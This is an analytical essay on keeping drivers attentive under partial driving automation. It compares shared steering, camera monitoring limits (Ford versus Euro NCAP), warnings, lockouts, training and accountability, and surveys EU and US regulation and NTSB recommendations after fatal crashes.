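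Drivers tried two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel how the automation was steering. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel hard enough, and gradually resumed after the driver had eased off for a second.

With shared control, drivers responded sooner, used less force and had more time to spare before a collision. Time to spare differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Reaction time differed by much more, 1.3 standard deviations, but that result is less trustworthy because the researchers identified the driver's response differently in the two modes. In shared control, they counted a response as starting when the driver's force on the wheel opposed the automation's, which could happen just because the driver was already holding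 the wheel firmly when it started to turn.

After each trial, drivers rated how much control they had, how responsible they felt, and how well they and the car understood each other. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did, and confirmed only one. Drivers who struggled less against the automation felt that it understood them better, although it was only following a prerecorded path. How responsible drivers felt had no clear relationship with how often they took over. Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, the opposite of the prediction. A carmaker therefore can't show that its customers have enough control by asking them whether they feel in control.

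The experiment provides little evidence about fading attention, because each trial lasted less than two minutes and the researchers had warned drivers that the automation might cause a collision. Drivers also had no pedals. George and colleagues offer the results only as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring control.

### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

A regulator could reasonably complain that carmakers can't work out what to build from the theory of meaningful human control. The theory doesn't specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also say it doesn't determine how much control people need before it is fair to hold them responsible. Ford and the Honda driver's family could both accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether the car met it. Scoring doesn't solve this, since two evaluators can give the same driver different scores.

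Defenders of the standard could reply that the law already relies on vague standards, such as "reasonable care" in negligence cases. But courts have had generations of cases to work out what reasonable care means, and they mostly apply it after someone has been hurt. A carmaker needs to know whether a car is acceptable before selling it.

Meaningful human control is therefore a poor rule for regulators to enforce directly, but it can help them choose rules they can enforce. For example, they could require carmakers to tell drivers about every kind of hazard a system ignores by design, and to run tests in which ordinary owners, after months of use, have to respond to a stopped car. An inspector can check whether a manual mentions stopped cars, or how many owners braked in time, without settling any philosophical question.

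### Hands on the wheel

A carmaker can check on drivers cheaply by sensing force on the steering wheel, but this is poor evidence of attention. In the month-long Tesla trial, many drivers got warnings while they had a hand on the wheel, and some triggered the sensor with a knee. After its Mountain View investigation, the NTSB repeated a 2017 recommendation asking six carmakers that relied on this method alone to find a better one. By March 2026, it considered the responses of five of them acceptable.

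Railways had a similar problem long before carmakers did. On many trains, the driver must hold down a pedal, and the train brakes if the driver releases it. Because a slumped body or a heavy bag can hold down a pedal, engineers built vigilance devices that require the driver to do something at intervals. On German trains, for example, the driver has to release the pedal briefly at least every 30 seconds. With enough repetition, the movement becomes automatic, and a driver can keep making it even when too drowsy to respond to a signal.

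Nudging a steering wheel can just as easily become a habit. The check can still catch a driver who has passed out or climbed into the back seat, but neither passing it thousands of times nor failing it shows whether a driver was watching the road.

### How long may a driver look away?

Cameras are better than steering sensors because they measure where the driver is looking. How much they help depends on the limits the carmaker sets. The NTSB compared Ford's 2022 system with the requirements for top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety.

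| | Ford Mustang Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted, with a limit of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

In the San Antonio crash, Ford's second warning came 8 seconds before impact, probably after the driver had looked at the center screen for 5 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's 3-second limit on long looks, the warning would have come about 10 seconds before impact, when the Honda was roughly 1,100 feet away instead of 880.

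It is harder to say what the limit on repeated looks would have done. The NTSB says that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It apparently added the 4 seconds he spent looking at the screen just before the crash to the two earlier looks, of 5 to 8 seconds each, that had triggered the warnings. But the first of those looks ended 29 seconds before the crash, so only its last second fell within the 30-second period. The recordings therefore directly support only about 10 to 13 seconds, though he may also have looked away at times they don't cover.

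The most important question under Euro NCAP's rule is whether he ever looked at the road for two full seconds. If he didn't do so between Ford's two warnings, the 10-second limit would have run out by the second warning at the latest, and probably sooner. His later glances at the road, none longer than 0.4 seconds, would not have reset the timer.

But the detailed gaze record covers only the last 5 seconds, so he might have looked at the road for 2 seconds right after the second warning. That would have reset Euro NCAP's clock too, and his last few looks at the screen were too short to trigger another warning before the crash. If he had reset the clock only between the two warnings, the next warning would probably have come in the last 3 seconds, too late for him to stop.

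Under Euro NCAP's rule, he would therefore have received at least one better-timed warning, and quite possibly a persistent one. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether that would have led him to recognize the Honda.

Euro NCAP's phone requirement is relevant to the Philadelphia crash. Ford's camera, mounted on the steering column, couldn't see what was between the top of the wheel and the windshield, so the system counted looking at a phone there as looking at the road. A second camera with a different view might have seen the phone.

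The system also can't detect whether a driver is falling asleep. Ford sells a separate feature that detects drowsiness from changes in how someone steers, but it doesn't work while the car is doing the steering. No rule based on a driver's eyes can identify someone who is daydreaming, like Carla.

### Warnings and lockouts

Warnings are effective at getting drivers to do whatever stops the warning, as in the Tesla trial, but they can't make drivers recognize a hazard, as Victor's test-track experiment showed. Warnings that get louder help a driver who missed the first one, but are less useful when the driver looks up, silences the chime and looks down again.

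The NTSB wants warnings that use more than one sense from the start and are timed to keep glances away from the road short. This is sensible, but drivers may treat frequent, needless warnings as a nuisance. A system that warns after 3 seconds of looking away, but whose camera often misreads glasses or sunlight, could therefore work worse than one that warns after 4 seconds and has a reliable camera.

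Lockouts penalize drivers for ignoring warnings, and they distinguish between drivers, since most drivers in the Tesla trial never had one. But George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, could end a lockout by parking for a moment, and a thirty-second penalty doesn't discourage much. If Tesla had locked him out for a week after his fifth strikeout, he would have had a much stronger reason to change, and the company would have had a much better defense in court.

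Longer lockouts could make driving more dangerous, because drivers who love their phones may keep using them while steering by hand. The benefit for fairness is clearer, since someone who has lost the system for a week because of inattention can hardly say afterwards that they didn't know they had a problem.

### Sharing the steering

Carmakers can also leave some of the steering to the driver. If drivers can turn the wheel a little without switching the system off, and the system doesn't hold the car perfectly in the middle of the lane, they can feel its small errors and correct them. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), cited by the NTSB, found that this kind of shared steering kept drivers more engaged but made the car's path less precise.

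This fits with much of the other evidence. Pilots' minds wandered far less while they were adjusting the automation, and the Volvo drivers whose car steered more continuously became more distracted than those with the earlier software. Shared control also did better in sudden failures in the Delft experiment. Of all the safeguards, shared steering has the best explanation for why it should work, since it removes some of the idleness that makes supervision difficult. But the direct evidence comes from small studies, none of which shows that shared steering prevents crashes.

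Keeping drivers involved in steering also conflicts with the smooth, hands-free driving that carmakers sell. BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering corrections, but neither driver in the two fatal crashes was making any, and in hands-free mode they didn't need to. A car that wanders slightly in its lane feels worse on a test drive than one that stays centered. A carmaker that chose the smoother version for this reason would be partly responsible for the drivers who stopped paying attention.

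### Teaching drivers and making them answer for mistakes

Driver education could correct simple ignorance. For example, a dealer could explain Ford's 65 mph rule in one sentence. Education can also correct badly mistaken beliefs. In a survey of owners that the NTSB cites, the share who were comfortable treating their partly automated cars as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

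Education does much less to address inattention. The NTSB didn't consider unfamiliarity with the system a factor in any of its investigations of partial automation. In a focus group that Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe, 11 Dutch driving examiners complained that nobody takes responsibility for making sure buyers understand these features. But they didn't want driver training to include monitoring, because they thought monitoring would require extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has. They preferred systems that didn't make monitoring a key part of driving.

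Training may make blame fairer even if it doesn't prevent many crashes. A driver who has practiced taking over and knows which hazards the car doesn't respond to can better decide whether to use the system. But it would be unfair to treat a 20-minute lesson as proof that the driver can stay alert for two hours.

People may also supervise more carefully if they expect to answer for how they supervised. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid and told some that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often. Being accountable for narrower things, such as how well they tracked a target, didn't have this benefit.

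This is more encouraging than the earlier finding that ordering students to verify the aid's advice made no significant difference. It also suggests that carmakers should be careful about what they hold drivers accountable for, because a driver who has to answer for keeping a hand on the wheel will do that but may not pay attention to the road.

Drivers are already legally accountable for crashes, but most never have a serious one, so they may rarely think about it. The students in the experiment, by contrast, expected to be questioned as soon as they finished. A summary after each trip showing drivers how often they had looked away would be closer to what the students faced, perhaps with an insurance discount for those who did well. Drivers might object to an insurer watching their eyes, and the experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last for as long as people own a car.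 Such summaries are worth testing, but the evidence doesn't show that threatening drivers with harsher punishment after a crash would make them more attentive.

### What regulators require

Europe has stricter rules on driver attention than the United States. The table gives the main rules and ratings.

| | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Law | Cameras or similar systems that warn distracted drivers, in new models since 2024 and all new cars since July 2026 |
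| United Nations Regulation 171 | Law in countries that apply it | Systems that assist with steering and speed must check that the driver is engaged and give escalating warnings |
| Euro NCAP | Rating | Limits on long and repeated looks away, and phone detection |
| IIHS | Rating | Monitoring of eyes, head and hands, and resistance to tricks such as a weight on the wheel |
| United States | No federal standard | Nothing specific on monitoring drivers during partial automation |

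The EU's warning systems must work during manual driving as well as when the automation is on, which makes sense because drivers also look at phones while steering. Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but a carmaker that wants to advertise five stars has a strong reason to meet their criteria. In 2024, Euro NCAP also began testing adaptive cruise control, including how a car traveling at up to 81 mph responds to a stationary vehicle. A system that doesn't respond to stopped cars above 65 mph would presumably do badly in that test.

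Crash recordings matter for fairness because a driver who was watching the road may need them to prove it. The EU requires cars to record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. In the United States, NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds in 2024, but the rule covers data such as speed and braking, not partial automation. The agency planned to propose adding data on partial automation, then dropped the plan in 2025.

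The NTSB can only make recommendations, and US regulators have often been slow to follow them. In 2017, it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that cars with automation should record. In 2020, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA later told investigators that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could write standards on its own. NHTSA presented early research results in November 2025.

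In March 2026, the NTSB closed these requests and replaced them with more specific ones. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that counts repeated short looks away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. It also asked for recordings of when the automation was available and on, and what warnings it gave. The NTSB immediately classified the response on recordings as unacceptable because of the years of inaction on the earlier request, and it was still awaiting a response on driver monitoring. Ford replied that investigators found no defect, but didn't say whether it will change the five-second clock.

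### Should carmakers skip partial automation?

Calvert and colleagues mention researchers who think that systems requiring an immediate response from the driver should never be on the road. Their case is fairly strong, because partial automation gives people a job they do badly, and crash studies haven't found that it makes driving safer. Automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes, works just as well when the driver is steering. Bainbridge's rule also supports their view, since a driver approaching a stopped car on a highway has only seconds to respond.

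However, carmakers that skip Level 2 have to sell something else, and Level 3 still relies on drivers to take over when the car signals them to. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report an analysis that compared the tasks at each level with drivers' skills and found a critical mismatch around Level 3. Level 4 avoids the problem within the conditions the car can handle, but a carmaker can't achieve it just by deciding to. In the meantime, a ban would take away a feature that many people like and that existing studies haven't shown to cause more crashes overall.

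Regulators can also set different rules for different kinds of partial automation. A car that helps with the steering while the driver holds the wheel puts much less strain on the driver's attention than one that steers for an hour while the driver sits still, so a regulator could allow the first and set stricter conditions for the second. The NTSB has recommended federal guidelines that would base the maximum speed of such systems on what they can handle. It called BlueCruise's 113 mph limit in hands-required mode "clearly excessive."

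The evidence supports restricting hands-free driving more than it supports abolishing partial automation. Ford could make the cruise control respond to stopped cars at every speed it allows, or it could end hands-free mode at 65 mph. The second option might irritate customers on a highway with a 70 mph limit. But if a carmaker can't make the car respond to a stopped vehicle at 75 mph, and can't keep the driver attentive enough to respond instead, it shouldn't sell hands-free driving at that speed and leave the driver to take the blame.
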